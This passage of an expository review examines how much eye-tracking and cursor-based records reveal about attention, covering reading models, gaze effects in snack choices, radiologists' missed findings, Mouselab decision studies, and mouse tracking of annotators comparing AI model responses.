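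Rayner suggests that saccades that fall short may explain some of the positive results. If a reader aims for a rare word but lands on the end of the word before it, they will attend to the rare word while the gaze log records a long fixation on the earlier word. This would look like evidence for SWIFT even if the reader were identifying one word at a time.

SWIFT predicts that readers benefit from previewing the word two places ahead, which supporters of E-Z Reader didn't originally expect. Vasilev and Angele analyzed 11 experiments and estimated the benefit at about 5 milliseconds, with an 87% probability that it exceeds 1 millisecond for first fixations and a 77% probability for gaze duration. Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't settle the dispute between the two models, because later simulations showed that E-Z Reader can also produce a small one.

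Fixation times can be used as evidence whichever model is right, because in both models readers look longer at harder words. Disappearing-text experiments support this directly. Each word vanishes 50 to 60 milliseconds after the reader fixates it, yet people read almost normally, and they keep their eyes on the empty spot longer if the word was rare. Nothing is left to see, so the extra time must come from processing the word. The effect of word frequency disappears when people search a text for a particular word instead of reading it, which suggests that the effect depends on their goal.

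A good model of the lag should also predict the results of experiments that its builders didn't use to fit it. *Predictive modeling of parafoveal information processing during reading* trains a model on ordinary reading, then uses it to predict the effects of experimental changes to the text. This is a stricter test than fitting the model to those results.

Both models are weaker on anything larger than a word. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* calls their inability to account for the effects of higher-level language processing a widely acknowledged shortcoming. E-Z Reader has since gained a stage for fitting each word into the sentence, however. Rayner argues that comprehension affects eye movements mainly when something goes wrong. People who read that Jane used a pump to inflate a large carrot slow down as soon as they reach "carrot". If a word is merely implausible, they tend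 to slow down a little later. Someone who reads a sentence smoothly but disbelieves it may leave much the same gaze record as someone who believes it.

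## Choosing between two snacks when one is hidden

In a reading experiment, researchers know what the unfixated word is and can test whether a preview of it speeds up reading. An unfixated snack is harder to study, because how much it should count in a choice depends on the chooser's tastes. Decision researchers therefore ask people to rate snacks one at a time and then choose between pairs, to see whether looking affects choices beyond what the ratings predict. People tend to choose the snack they look at longer and the one they look at last, even when they rated both the same. An influential model of this pattern includes a number for how much the unfixated snack counts, which gives a rough idea of how much a gaze log leaves out.

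### The attentional drift-diffusion model

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published the attentional drift-diffusion model in 2010. As Eum, Dolbier and Rangel (2023), in *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, describe it, a person choosing between two snacks keeps a running tally of evidence. The tally starts near zero, rises when the evidence favors the left snack and falls when it favors the right one. The person chooses the left snack if the tally reaches +1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. Its average rate of change, called the drift, depends on where they are looking:

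- While they look at the left snack, the drift is d(V_left − θV_right).
- While they look at the right snack, the drift is d(θV_left − V_right).

V_left and V_right are the person's ratings of the snacks, d sets how fast evidence builds up, and θ (theta) is the weight given to the snack the person isn't looking at. Where they look makes no difference if θ is 1, while a snack is ignored whenever they look away from it if θ is 0. The model also adds random noise at every moment, so people sometimes choose the snack they like less.

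Suppose someone rates pretzels 4 and raisins 3, and θ is 0.52. While they look at the pretzels, the drift is 4 − (0.52 × 3), or 2.44, times d, which favors the pretzels. While they look at the raisins, the drift is (0.52 × 4) − 3, or −0.92, times d, which favors the raisins. The table compares these drifts with those for other values of θ.

| θ | Drift while looking at pretzels | Drift while looking at raisins | Average drift if looking time is split evenly | Share of looking time on raisins that cancels the pretzels' advantage |
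|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | None does |
| 0.52 | +2.44 | −0.92 | +0.76 | 73% |
| 0.29 | +3.13 | −1.84 | +0.65 | 63% |
| 0 | +4 | −3 | +0.5 | 57% |

Someone who divides their time evenly will tend to choose the pretzels, whatever θ is. But the lower θ is, the less extra time on the raisins it takes for the evidence to favor them.

In the model, gaze can influence the choice, but where people look is assumed not to depend on the tally so far. Much of the dispute about the model concerns this assumption.

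### Taking the other snack off the screen

People might give weight to a snack they aren't looking at because they can see it peripherally or because they remember it. To find out how much peripheral vision contributes, Eum and colleagues compared choices made with and without it. Fifty adults who had not eaten for two hours rated 60 snacks and then made 360 or 400 choices between pairs. In half of the choices, both snacks stayed on the screen. In the other half, the screen showed two empty boxes, and each snack appeared only while the participant was looking at its box. Mouselab, an older method, similarly uses boxes that open under a cursor. At the end, participants received the snack they had chosen on one random trial, which gave them a reason to choose what they wanted.

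Hiding the unfixated snack lowered θ from 0.52 to 0.29. The researchers developed their analyses on 25 participants, then repeated them on the other 25. θ fell from 0.54 to 0.38 in the first group and from 0.51 to 0.20 in the second, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

Hiding one snack also changed a measure that doesn't rely on the model. When people had rated two snacks equally, they were 2.5 times as likely to choose the one they had looked at last as the other if both were visible (about 71% of choices), and 5 times as likely if the other was hidden (about 83%).

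Other measures of the bias didn't double. Looking at one snack for a second longer than the other raised the chance of choosing it by about 24 percentage points, whether or not the other snack was visible. An unusually long first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it only when both were visible, and the fitted model couldn't account for this difference. The paper's title therefore describes θ and the last look better than the effects of looking time.

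People chose about equally well whether or not one snack was hidden. They picked the snack they had rated higher 86.5% of the time when both were visible and 87.6% when one was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they took about 520 milliseconds longer when one was hidden, mainly because each fixation lasted longer. They also spent a larger share of their time on the better snack, which in the model helps them choose it. Comparing only their choices would have missed these effects of hiding a snack.

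### What θ measures

When the other snack was hidden, people saw only an empty box in its place. Since θ was still above zero, they must have been using their memory of the snack. Eum and colleagues describe this as covert attention to the unfixated item, though people couldn't see the item. Memory also affected how long people looked. After the first fixation, they spent less time on a snack if they had rated the other one highly, even when the other one was hidden. In a study by Weilbächer and colleagues, θ was lower still, at 0.12, when people chose entirely from memory, compared with 0.42 when the options were visible.

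The weight may not divide into 0.29 from memory and the remaining 0.23 from peripheral vision. People who can see both snacks have less need to remember them, so memory may contribute less when both are visible. The 0.29 is also probably too low, because the model treated participants as if they knew what was in the other box during their first look, when they couldn't have.

The value of θ depends on where zero lies on the rating scale, so a θ of 0.52 does not mean that people take in 52% of an unfixated snack. If two snacks are both rated 4 and θ is 0.52, looking at one of them shifts the drift by 0.48 × 4, or 1.92. If the lowest rating counted as 0 instead of 1, both snacks would be rated 3, and a θ of 0.36 would produce the same shift. θ also depends on the fitting method. In the original 2010 data, it averaged 0.52 across participants but was 0.3 in the best-fitting model. Comparing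 θ between two conditions of one experiment is safer, because the scale and the method stay the same.

Eum and colleagues caution that peripheral vision may matter less for items that are harder to recognize that way. They showed snacks as large pictures, two at a time. The shopper could probably recognize a familiar jar of coffee out of the corner of her eye more easily than she could read its price.

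### Letters flashed over the options

The model gives the unfixated option the same weight throughout a choice. *Covert attention is flexibly allocated in value-guided choice* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attention to that option stays constant. Thirty-one people chose between two patches of orange and cyan dots, and earned more if they picked the patch with more dots of a target color. A third patch contained no dots and was irrelevant to the choice. Once participants had been looking at one of the options for 220 milliseconds, letters flashed at all three locations for 150 milliseconds. After choosing, participants reported any letters they had noticed. They should have been more likely to notice a letter at a patch they had been covertly attending to.

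Participants reported the letter at the unfixated option more often than the letter at the irrelevant patch. They also became more accurate as the unfixated option's value rose relative to that of the option they were looking at. This held after the researchers controlled for each letter's distance from the participant's gaze. Participants paid less attention to the unfixated option when its dots were hidden, which supports the view that hiding a snack reduces covert attention to it.

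Attention to the unfixated option was also related to what people chose. Participants were biased against whichever option they weren't looking at when they decided, and, as in the snack experiment, the bias was stronger when that option was hidden. But it was weaker on trials in which they had correctly reported the letter there. Two people, or one person on two trials, could therefore have the same gaze log but give the unfixated option different weights.

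The experiment is an imperfect model of ordinary choice. Participants knew they would have to report letters from several places, which may have encouraged them to spread their attention, even though their reports didn't affect their pay. Also, a patch's value was its share of target-colored dots, so the color itself may have drawn their attention.

Li and colleagues extended this work in a 2026 preprint, posted in January as *Bidirectional links between covert attention and value-guided choice* and revised in June as *Covert attention dynamically shapes decision making*. The January version reports that an option's value affects how much covert attention people give it, and that covert attention in turn changes how they value it and what they choose. It also reports that covert and overt attention have separate and competing effects on choice. If so, researchers can't account for covert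 attention by applying a single weight to a gaze log.

### Choosing on information nobody looked at

Li's participants had been told to watch for letters. In *Covert attention leads to fast and accurate decision-making*, Perkovic, Schoemann and colleagues (2022) searched five published studies that had given no such instruction for cases in which people chose the best option or rejected the worst by evaluating information they had not looked at directly. Most participants did this, especially when the information was large or visually striking enough to identify in peripheral vision.

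A person can also pick the best option by luck, so one such choice is weak evidence of covert attention, and the argument depends on the pattern across many choices. Decisions that involved covert attention were faster. Perkovic and colleagues suggest that people save time by processing several pieces of information at once. The association could also have other explanations, such as some options being so obviously good that people both recognize them peripherally and choose them quickly.

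Experiments with monkeys provide more direct evidence, because researchers can control what each picture means to the animal. In *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes*, Cavanagh, Malalasekera and colleagues (2019) recorded two macaques making more than 21,000 choices between pictures. Each picture stood for a certain amount of reward or a certain chance of getting one, and the monkeys chose with a joystick. They typically looked at a picture within about 150 milliseconds of its appearing, and their first look tended to go to the more valuable one, so they must have judged the pictures' values before looking directly at either.

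The monkeys also spent less time on the first picture they looked at, and were more likely to look at the other one, if the other one's value was high. When they looked at only one picture before choosing, the other's value still influenced their choice, though less than the value of the one they had looked at. A gaze log of those trials would make it look as if they had ignored the other picture.

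But the monkeys' first looks didn't always match their preferences. With pictures they had learned that day, they chose well from the start, but their first looks were close to random and only gradually came to favor the better picture. When one picture was new and the other familiar, they tended to look at the new one first but showed no preference for choosing it.

People in snack experiments don't show the same early preference. In the study by Eum and colleagues, people were no more likely to look first at the better snack than at the worse one, and more than three-quarters of first looks went to the left snack. Cavanagh and colleagues suggest that people differ from the monkeys because human studies use many different items and show each only a few times, whereas the monkeys had seen the familiar pictures over 100 times. If so, covert valuation would be more likely for a shopper's usual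 brand than for one she has never bought.

Covert valuation also seems to work less well when a choice involves trade-offs. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) had two monkeys choose between pairs of drinks. Each drink was represented by two bars, one showing its sweetness and the other the chance of receiving it. The monkeys often didn't look at all four bars, although both sweetness and probability affected their choices. When one drink was better on both counts, one monkey looked at it first on 76.5% of trials and the other on 68.5%. Across all trials, including those where one drink was sweeter and the other more likely, they looked first at the drink they ended up choosing only 62.2% and 52.7% of the time. A shopper working out which coffee is cheaper by weight faces this kind of problem,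 because they have to combine two numbers for each jar.

### Does looking at something make people choose it?

People may choose what they look at because looking makes it more attractive, or they may look at it because they already prefer it. In *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option’s Value*, Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with someone who reaches for the item they want. The hand moves toward the item just before the choice is complete, but nobody would say that reaching created the preference. To find out whether looking affects preference, researchers have to change where people look or attend.

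Pleskac and colleagues did this with two fields of rapidly changing dots, described to participants as fish surfacing in two ponds. Some participants chose a pond to fish in and were paid for the fish that surfaced at the next instant. Others judged which pond had more fish on average. Before the ponds appeared, a red dot flashed on one side or in the center for 67 milliseconds. Participants knew the flash gave no information about the right answer, but such flashes draw attention anyway, as in the cueing experiments.

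Drawing attention to a pond had a larger effect on the group choosing where to fish than on the other group. Attention can also change how things look, but if a flash had only made one pond seem fuller, it should have affected both groups equally. The effect was also larger for people choosing where to fish in another experiment, in which the ponds appeared one at a time and the researchers varied how long each was visible. Pleskac and colleagues concluded that attention increases an option's value as well as its visual prominence. Yang and Bhatia (2026), in *Dynamic attribute activation explains gaze biases in choice*, propose that this happens because looking at an option brings some of its attributes to mind.

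But the effect is usually small. Bhatnagar and Orquin combined experiments that manipulated attention in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022) and described the evidence as "mixed and highly contended". According to *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026), which cites their results, these manipulations typically move choices by 2 to 4 percentage points from 50%, whereas 71% of choices went to the last-fixated snack when both were visible. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a flash or a longer exposure may change people's attention only slightly. But the gap would also make sense if much of the link between gaze and choice came from people looking at what they had already chosen.

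### Looking at what they have already chosen

*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* reanalyzed six food-choice studies, including the 2010 study, to test two predictions of the attentional drift-diffusion model. Both predictions follow from how the model multiplies value by θ.

One prediction is that the last look matters more when people like both snacks. With a θ of 0.52, looking at one of two snacks shifts the drift by 1.92 if both are rated 4, but by only 0.96 if both are rated 2. In the four datasets that allowed a test, the last look mattered no more for well-liked snacks, and in some it mattered less.

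The model also predicts that when people choose the snack they rated lower, they will usually have spent much more time looking at it, because extra looking can make up for a lower rating. But the extra time people spent looking at their chosen snack was about the same whether they had rated it higher or lower. Unreliable ratings could blur this comparison, because someone who seems to choose against their ratings may have misjudged the snacks when rating them. Adding this rating noise to the model didn't remove the mismatch.

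The researchers then built a model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. In this model, people make up their minds, then look at the snack they have chosen while their hand is still preparing to press the key. Since eyes move faster than hands, they are usually looking at the chosen snack when they press. The researchers fitted the model to choices and response times alone, but it still reproduced the link between the last look and the choice, as well as the gaze cascade, the tendency for people to look more and more at the option they are about to choose.

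People were even more likely to be looking at the chosen snack in the 200 milliseconds after they pressed the key than in the 200 milliseconds before. Looking at it after the key press could not have affected the choice. When other studies asked people to pick the item they didn't want, people looked more at that item. Again, their gaze seems to follow the item they select, whether or not they like it.

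This model also fails to explain some of the results. Total looking time predicted people's choices more strongly than it should under this model. When people looked back and forth only once or twice, they were also more likely to choose the snack they looked at first if that first look was longer, which is hard to explain if they hadn't yet decided. A combination of the two models didn't fully fit the data either. The researchers concluded that gaze before the key press probably reflects both the process of deciding and the decision itself.

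If part of the bias comes after the decision, θ is too low, and people would be giving unfixated snacks more weight while deciding than the estimated 0.52. This is because the attentional drift-diffusion model counts a look at an already chosen snack as a cause of the choice, and accounts for it by discounting the other snack more heavily. Looks after the decision may not explain why hiding a snack would double the effect of the last look, unless people who can see only one snack at a time like to check their choice before pressing the key.

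Recent experiments on losses give another reason to doubt the standard model. If two gambles are both worth −4 and θ is 0.52, looking at the left one gives a drift of −4 + (0.52 × 4), or −1.92, which favors the right one. The model therefore predicts that people choosing between bad options will tend to reject the one they look at longer. In *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026) tested this in two experiments and found that people still favored the option they looked at longer and the one they looked at last, as strongly as they did with gains. They propose that people judge each loss against roughly the worst one available, which makes every option's value slightly positive. The same pattern would appear if people looked at whichever loss they had already decided to accept.

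Early looks are less open to this objection, because people are less likely to have decided by then. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, used early looks to explain why time pressure makes people more sensitive to wording. Forty students chose between a gamble and a sure amount of equal expected value, with either no time limit or one second to decide. The sure amount was worded as a gain, such as keeping 15 of 60 points, or as a loss, such as losing 45. A common explanation is that hurried people rely on a quick emotional reaction to the word "lose".

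The gaze records supported another explanation. Under time pressure, the students' early attention shifted strongly toward cues that predicted reward, and they stopped searching sooner, so the wording had more influence on their choices. An emotional reaction is still possible, but it may not be needed to explain the effect. The researchers could not have found this explanation from the choices alone, because both accounts predict that time pressure makes wording matter more.

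## Radiologists who look without seeing and see without looking

When researchers know where a tumor is on an X-ray, they can check a radiologist's report against it and compare the report with where the radiologist looked. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites estimates that 3 to 5% of everyday radiology reports contain an error. In 60 to 80% of errors, the radiologist fails to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. Eye-tracking studies have found that radiologists often look directly at the abnormalities they miss. They can also judge better than chance whether an image is abnormal after seeing it too briefly to search it.

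### Three ways to miss a nodule

Lung nodules are small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. In a 1978 study, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements while they searched chest X-rays for nodules, then sorted the nodules they missed into three groups. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give the criteria:

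| Type of miss | Gaze record | Presumed cause | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | The clinician didn't look in the right place | About 30% |
| Recognition error | Gaze stayed within 2.8 degrees for less than 600 ms | The clinician didn't pick out the nodule from its background | About 25% |
| Decision error | Gaze stayed within 2.8 degrees for more than 600 ms | The clinician noticed something but judged it normal | About 45% |

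By these criteria, the clinicians had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. For someone 60 centimeters from a screen, 2.8 degrees is about 3 centimeters, so a nodule within that distance of the point of gaze falls inside the fovea or just beyond its edge. But how far from the point of gaze people can detect a nodule depends on its size and surroundings. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite one study that put the most effective radius at 3.5 degrees, and another in which detection fell by half when nodules were 5 degrees from the point of gaze. A clinician whose gaze came no closer than 4 degrees to a nodule might have noticed it covertly and dismissed it, but the 1978 criteria would count the miss as a search error.

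The 600-millisecond cut-off is harder to defend. It is based on the idea that someone who looks at a nodule for longer than it takes to recognize one has probably noticed it and judged it harmless. A follow-up study offers some support, since looking for more than 300 milliseconds made clinicians' decisions more accurate but didn't make them better at recognizing nodules. However, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. One clinician might spot a nodule in 400 milliseconds, take it for a blood vessel and move on, which would wrongly count as a recognition error. Another might spend a full second on the same spot while examining a rib and never notice the nodule, which would wrongly count as a decision error.

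Berbaum and colleagues had radiologists describe their search aloud as they read chest X-rays. Adamo and colleagues report that fewer misses counted as decision errors when judged by these descriptions than by looking time, which suggests that the radiologists had never consciously considered some of the abnormalities they had looked at for a long time. But the radiologists who talked were also less likely to miss a second abnormality after finding one. Talking may have made them search more deliberately, which would be a case of reactivity.

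Long looks are still useful clues. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) describes an experiment in which people read chest X-rays a second time after seeing where they had looked longest. Their performance improved by 16%, whereas a second look without this feedback made no difference. Something in those places had held their gaze the first time, even though they hadn't reported it.

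### A gorilla in the lung

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for nodules. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices that the radiologist scrolls through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the last scan. According to Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, and neither did any of 25 people without medical training.

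The eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 radiologists had looked straight at the gorilla. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists who missed it spent, on average, nearly 6 seconds on the slices that contained it and 329 milliseconds on the gorilla itself. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something unexpected but fully visible while attending to something else.

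The study shows that people can look directly at a large and bizarre object without recognizing it. People in the digit-adding study described earlier had only 130 milliseconds to look, but the radiologists could take as long as they liked. The study doesn't show how often radiologists overlook disease. These radiologists were searching for small, round, white spots, so they had reason to ignore anything that looked different. They also knew that gorillas don't occur in lungs, whereas a radiologist checking for pneumonia knows that the patient could also have cancer. The study also doesn't show that the radiologists took in nothing of the gorilla, since some may have registered an odd shape and ignored it because it clearly wasn't a nodule.

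In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues repeated the test with real disease. Fifty radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained swollen lymph nodes and a 9.1 cm breast mass. Afterward, 33 (66%) said the scan showed no signs of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said it showed no signs of swollen lymph nodes. The researchers then gave 30 other radiologists the same scan and a list of abnormalities to check for. Only one missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes, so both were easy to see for someone looking for them.

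Neither years of experience nor success at finding nodules predicted who would miss the mass. Radiologists who reported the mass had looked at it for 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 seconds for those who missed it, but this difference fell short of the researchers' own standard for sufficient evidence. Longer looks may have helped people notice the mass, or people may have looked longer because they had noticed it. At least one radiologist who missed the mass must have looked at it for nearly 4 seconds, given how much the looking times in that group varied.

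Hults and colleagues question whether this was strictly inattentional blindness. Radiologists know they should report unexpected findings, so they may have been giving them some attention, and noticing the lymph nodes could have prompted someone to look for other problems. The distinction matters for preventing such errors, but it doesn't affect what the study implies about gaze records. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, doctors read abdominal scans after hearing that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but didn't find significantly more abnormalities there than in the other organ.

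Expertise can make people less likely to notice what they are looking at. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), fingerprint analysts and novices judged whether pairs of prints matched. For some of them, thickened ridges on one print in the last pair formed a gorilla that covered most of the print. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, but only 2 of 20 analysts did, even though the analysts spent about twice as long on that pair. The analysts had probably learned to disregard thickened ridges, which can result from a finger pressing harder. Their matching judgments were correct 93% of the time, compared with 69% for novices. The difference in noticing depended on counting people who mentioned the gorilla only when asked, and there was no reliable difference when the gorilla was small and near the edge of the print.

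### What radiologists see in a glance

Kundel and Nodine also tested how much radiologists can see without moving their eyes. They showed them chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for them to look from one place to another. The radiologists' judgments were about 70% accurate, but nearly perfect with unlimited time. According to Wu and Wolfe, a later study varied the exposure time and found that performance leveled off after about 240 milliseconds.

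Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, for between 250 milliseconds and 2 seconds each and asked them to judge whether each one was normal. The radiologists did better than chance even at the shortest exposure. But when asked to mark the most suspicious place on an outline of the breast, they did no better than chance, however confident they were that something was wrong.

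In later experiments, radiologists still did better than chance when they saw only the patient's other breast, which had no lesion, or a mammogram from three years before the cancer showed clear signs. They were apparently responding to the overall texture of the tissue. Doing better than chance is far from enough for a diagnosis, but gaze records are especially poorly suited to capturing this kind of information, because people can get it without looking at any particular place.

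### Do experts take in the whole image?

According to the holistic-processing account, experts have learned what normal anatomy looks like and use peripheral vision to compare large parts of an image with it at once. They then look directly at anything that doesn't fit, while novices have to search piece by piece. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2017) reviews the evidence. Experts generally make fewer fixations and longer saccades than novices. They also reach the abnormality sooner, sometimes in less than a second, and on average examine only 15 to 20% of the image with the fovea. These skills seem to come from training rather than unusually good vision, since radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture.

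Experts may skip an area because they have already checked it peripherally, or because they know abnormalities are rarely there. Their gaze would look much the same either way, but the record is a fair account of what they examined only in the second case, because it leaves out peripheral checks.

*Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* describes an experiment that used briefly shown chest X-rays as cues in a task similar to Posner's. When an X-ray had a nodule on one side, radiologists' attention shifted to that side, even though the nodule was irrelevant to the task. This didn't happen with untrained people. X-rays without nodules didn't shift radiologists' attention toward the right lung, although nodules are about 1.5 times as common there as in the left. This suggests that the radiologists were responding to what they saw in the image rather than to their knowledge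 of where nodules usually are. But upside-down X-rays shifted radiologists' attention away from the nodule, which is hard to explain either way.

Other experiments limit what radiologists can see at one time. Carmody and colleagues found that radiologists did worse when they saw a chest X-ray in six sections, one after another, than when they saw it whole, mainly because they reported more nodules that weren't there. Experiments with gaze-contingent windows have also found that radiologists perform better when the window is larger. So radiologists use the area around their point of gaze, perhaps partly to check whether something suspicious looks like the tissue elsewhere. These experiments don't show that radiologists take in the whole image at first glance.

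An experiment that Sheridan and Reingold call pivotal directly tested whether experts get useful guidance from a first glance. Participants saw a medical image for 250 milliseconds, then searched it through a window that showed only the area within 2.5 degrees of their gaze. If a first glance guides experts, this preview should have helped them, but it didn't make experts or novices more accurate and sometimes made them less accurate. Experts did search slightly more efficiently after a preview when all the images were chest X-rays, but this could have been due to chance.

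Sheridan and Reingold suggest that holistic processing continues throughout the search, so the small window may have disrupted it. That would reconcile the result with the account, but it also makes the account harder to test. Gaze records would also be less informative, because radiologists would be using information from outside the fovea during every fixation. In one earlier study, experts said they were comparing different parts of an image, but their eyes didn't move back and forth between those parts. They may have been using peripheral vision to compare them, or they may have been mistaken.

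Much of this evidence comes from flat images, and radiologists seem to rely less on peripheral vision when reading CT scans. Van De Luecht and Reed report that people can detect nodules up to about 5 degrees from their point of gaze in X-rays but only about 2.7 degrees in CT. One CT study found that experts made shorter saccades than novices, possibly because the experts were "drilling," or keeping their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling through the slices.

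### What a radiologist's gaze record can support

CT scans also provide some of the best evidence that gaze records are informative. In a study by Rubin and colleagues, radiologists searched scans containing 157 nodules. Diagnostic Imaging reports that in 990 of 992 correct detections, the radiologist's gaze had come within 50 pixels of the nodule. Some radiologists may have noticed a nodule peripherally and then looked at it before reporting it. Even so, if the record shows that a radiologist never looked near a nodule, they very likely didn't report it.

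Knowing that radiologists did look near a nodule is much less informative. Of the nodules within the area each had searched, the least successful radiologist reported 47% and the most successful 83%. A gaze record can therefore show which areas a radiologist inspected closely, but not what they recognized there. Asking them afterward may not help much, because people are poor at remembering where they looked. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

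Gaze records also can't show everything a radiologist used, and they may leave out more as the radiologist gains experience. The most direct evidence comes from pathologists. Researchers showed them tissue samples at low magnification and asked where they would zoom in. Experts were more likely than less experienced observers to choose places they hadn't fixated. A gaze record would miss the information that led them there, so AI models trained on experts' gaze may be learning from some of the least complete records.

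## Recording thought with a cursor

A gaze record leaves out whatever people take in from the edges of their vision. Researchers can prevent peripheral reading by hiding the information and having people uncover it piece by piece with a mouse. The record then shows what information each person could have used. This method needs only an ordinary computer, so hundreds of people can take part from home. Psychologists also use the mouse to try to see how people make up their minds. They leave everything in view and record the path the cursor takes toward an answer, on the theory that it bends toward other answers the person is considering.

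### Boxes that open one at a time

Payne, Bettman and Johnson introduced a program called Mouselab in a 1988 study of choices between gambles. The program arranges the options and their attributes in a grid of closed boxes, which people open with the cursor. It records which boxes they open, in what order and for how long.

Suppose the shopper uses Mouselab to choose between two jars of coffee on price, weight and customer rating, which makes six boxes. Psychologists would look for signs of three strategies:

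- In weighted adding, she opens all six boxes, weights each attribute by its importance, and adds up a score for each jar.
- In equal weighting, she opens all six boxes and adds up the scores without weights.
- In take-the-best, she opens the two boxes for the attribute she trusts most. If the jars differ, she picks the better one and stops. Otherwise she goes on to the next attribute.

If she opens two boxes and then chooses, she was probably using take-the-best, since she couldn't have added up numbers she never saw. If she opens all six, she may have used either kind of adding, or she may have looked at everything and then gone by price. The order in which she opens them helps a little, because someone adding up a score for each jar has a reason to finish one jar before starting the other. But she can also remember a price and compare it with another later, without moving the mouse. The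 record is therefore good evidence of which numbers she didn't use, but only weak evidence of which ones she did.

When people in such studies were short of time, they mostly seemed to use strategies like take-the-best, in which a low price can't make up for a bad rating. Psychologists could take this as a sign that weighing several attributes takes more mental effort than people can manage in a hurry.

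*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a method for calculating which ways of searching are best once the effort of searching is counted against them, and tests its predictions on more than 2,300 people using Mouselab. The method produced both take-the-best and weighted adding on its own, so both are sensible strategies in Mouselab. But take-the-best is sensible partly because opening each box takes effort, which Mouselab itself imposes.

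### What hiding the boxes changes

Mouselab's record is more complete than a gaze log in one respect, because if the shopper never opens the box with B's price, she can use that price only by remembering or guessing it. But she has to move her hand to every number she wants to see, which shoppers don't normally do.

In 1996, Lohse and Johnson compared Mouselab with an eye tracker while people chose apartments and gambles. The two methods gave significantly different results on ten measures. Even people's choices differed, which makes this a clear case of reactivity. With Mouselab, people needed more time to get each piece of information and searched more systematically, so an orderly search in Mouselab may be partly a reaction to the method.

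Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, argued that Mouselab had also misled psychologists about hurried decisions. People might have relied on one attribute because they had no time to open more boxes, even though they could easily have weighed several. In one experiment, Glöckner and Betsch showed all the information openly, and in another they used standard Mouselab with various time limits. They concluded that people can do weighted adding extremely quickly when nothing restricts their search. A third experiment produced the same result with more complex problems and ruled out the use of a more elaborate shortcut. They attribute this speed to automatic processing, which combines many pieces of information at once instead of step by step.

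*Fast and effective* supports their view. Twenty-six people chose the better of two job candidates, using three to five attributes whose importance was stated. They took about 1.5 seconds on average and were right about 86% of the time. The researchers classified 59% of them as using weighted adding and 29% as using take-the-best, and the first group was more accurate but no slower. At 250 milliseconds per fixation, 1.5 seconds allows about six fixations, while two candidates with five attributes each have ten values to compare. An eye tracker might therefore miss some of the information these people used, and they would hardly have had time to find that information with a mouse.

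Later experiments with students at the University of Mannheim suggest that the need to search matters even when nothing is hidden. The students judged which of two fictitious cities was larger, using four clues of differing reliability. When the clues appeared in a grid, 47 of 83 students seemed to combine them automatically. When the same clues were scattered over a simple map, only 18 did, and most of the others seemed to work step by step. In another experiment, just shuffling the rows of the grid on every trial caused a similar shift.

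These classifications aren't certain. Automatic combination and deliberate weighted adding lead to the same choices, so the researchers had to tell them apart by decision times, which get noisier when people have to search. But take-the-best also became more common on the map, and noise in the times wouldn't explain that. If the finding is right, Mouselab is less unnatural than Glöckner and Betsch's results imply. It would misrepresent how someone decides from a neat comparison table, but a shopper hunting for price tags along a shelf may well decide step by step anyway.

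In *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*, Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011) proposed a compromise in which a box opens when the person looks at it, as in the experiment with hidden snacks. People don't have to move their hands, but researchers need an eye tracker again.

### Reading through a cursor

Wilcox and colleagues adapted the idea to text in 2024. In their method, Mouse Tracking for Reading, a program blurs the text and people move the cursor along the lines to reveal it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that people using this method skip words and go back to earlier ones much as they do in ordinary reading, and that it detects the effects of language on reading about as well as eye tracking does. Computer vision researchers have used similar displays to map where people attend in pictures.

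Psychologists had used cursor-based reading only for passages of a sentence or two. De Langis and colleagues tried it on longer texts to study preference annotation, in which people compare two responses from an AI model and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train models, but they rarely know how annotators arrive at them. The researchers recruited 300 people online and gave each ten comparisons, so three people judged each of 1,000 items. Each item, a prompt and two responses, averaged 356 words. The dataset is called PreferRead.

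The raw data are the times at which the cursor entered and left each character. De Langis and colleagues converted these into estimates of gaze as follows:

1. They added up the times for characters in the same word, which gave the length of each visit to the word.
2. They discarded visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably just passing over, and visits longer than 4 seconds, when the annotator had probably stopped reading.
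3. They added up the remaining visits to each word.
4. They gave each word a score from 0 (no recorded time) to 5 (much more time than was typical for that trial).

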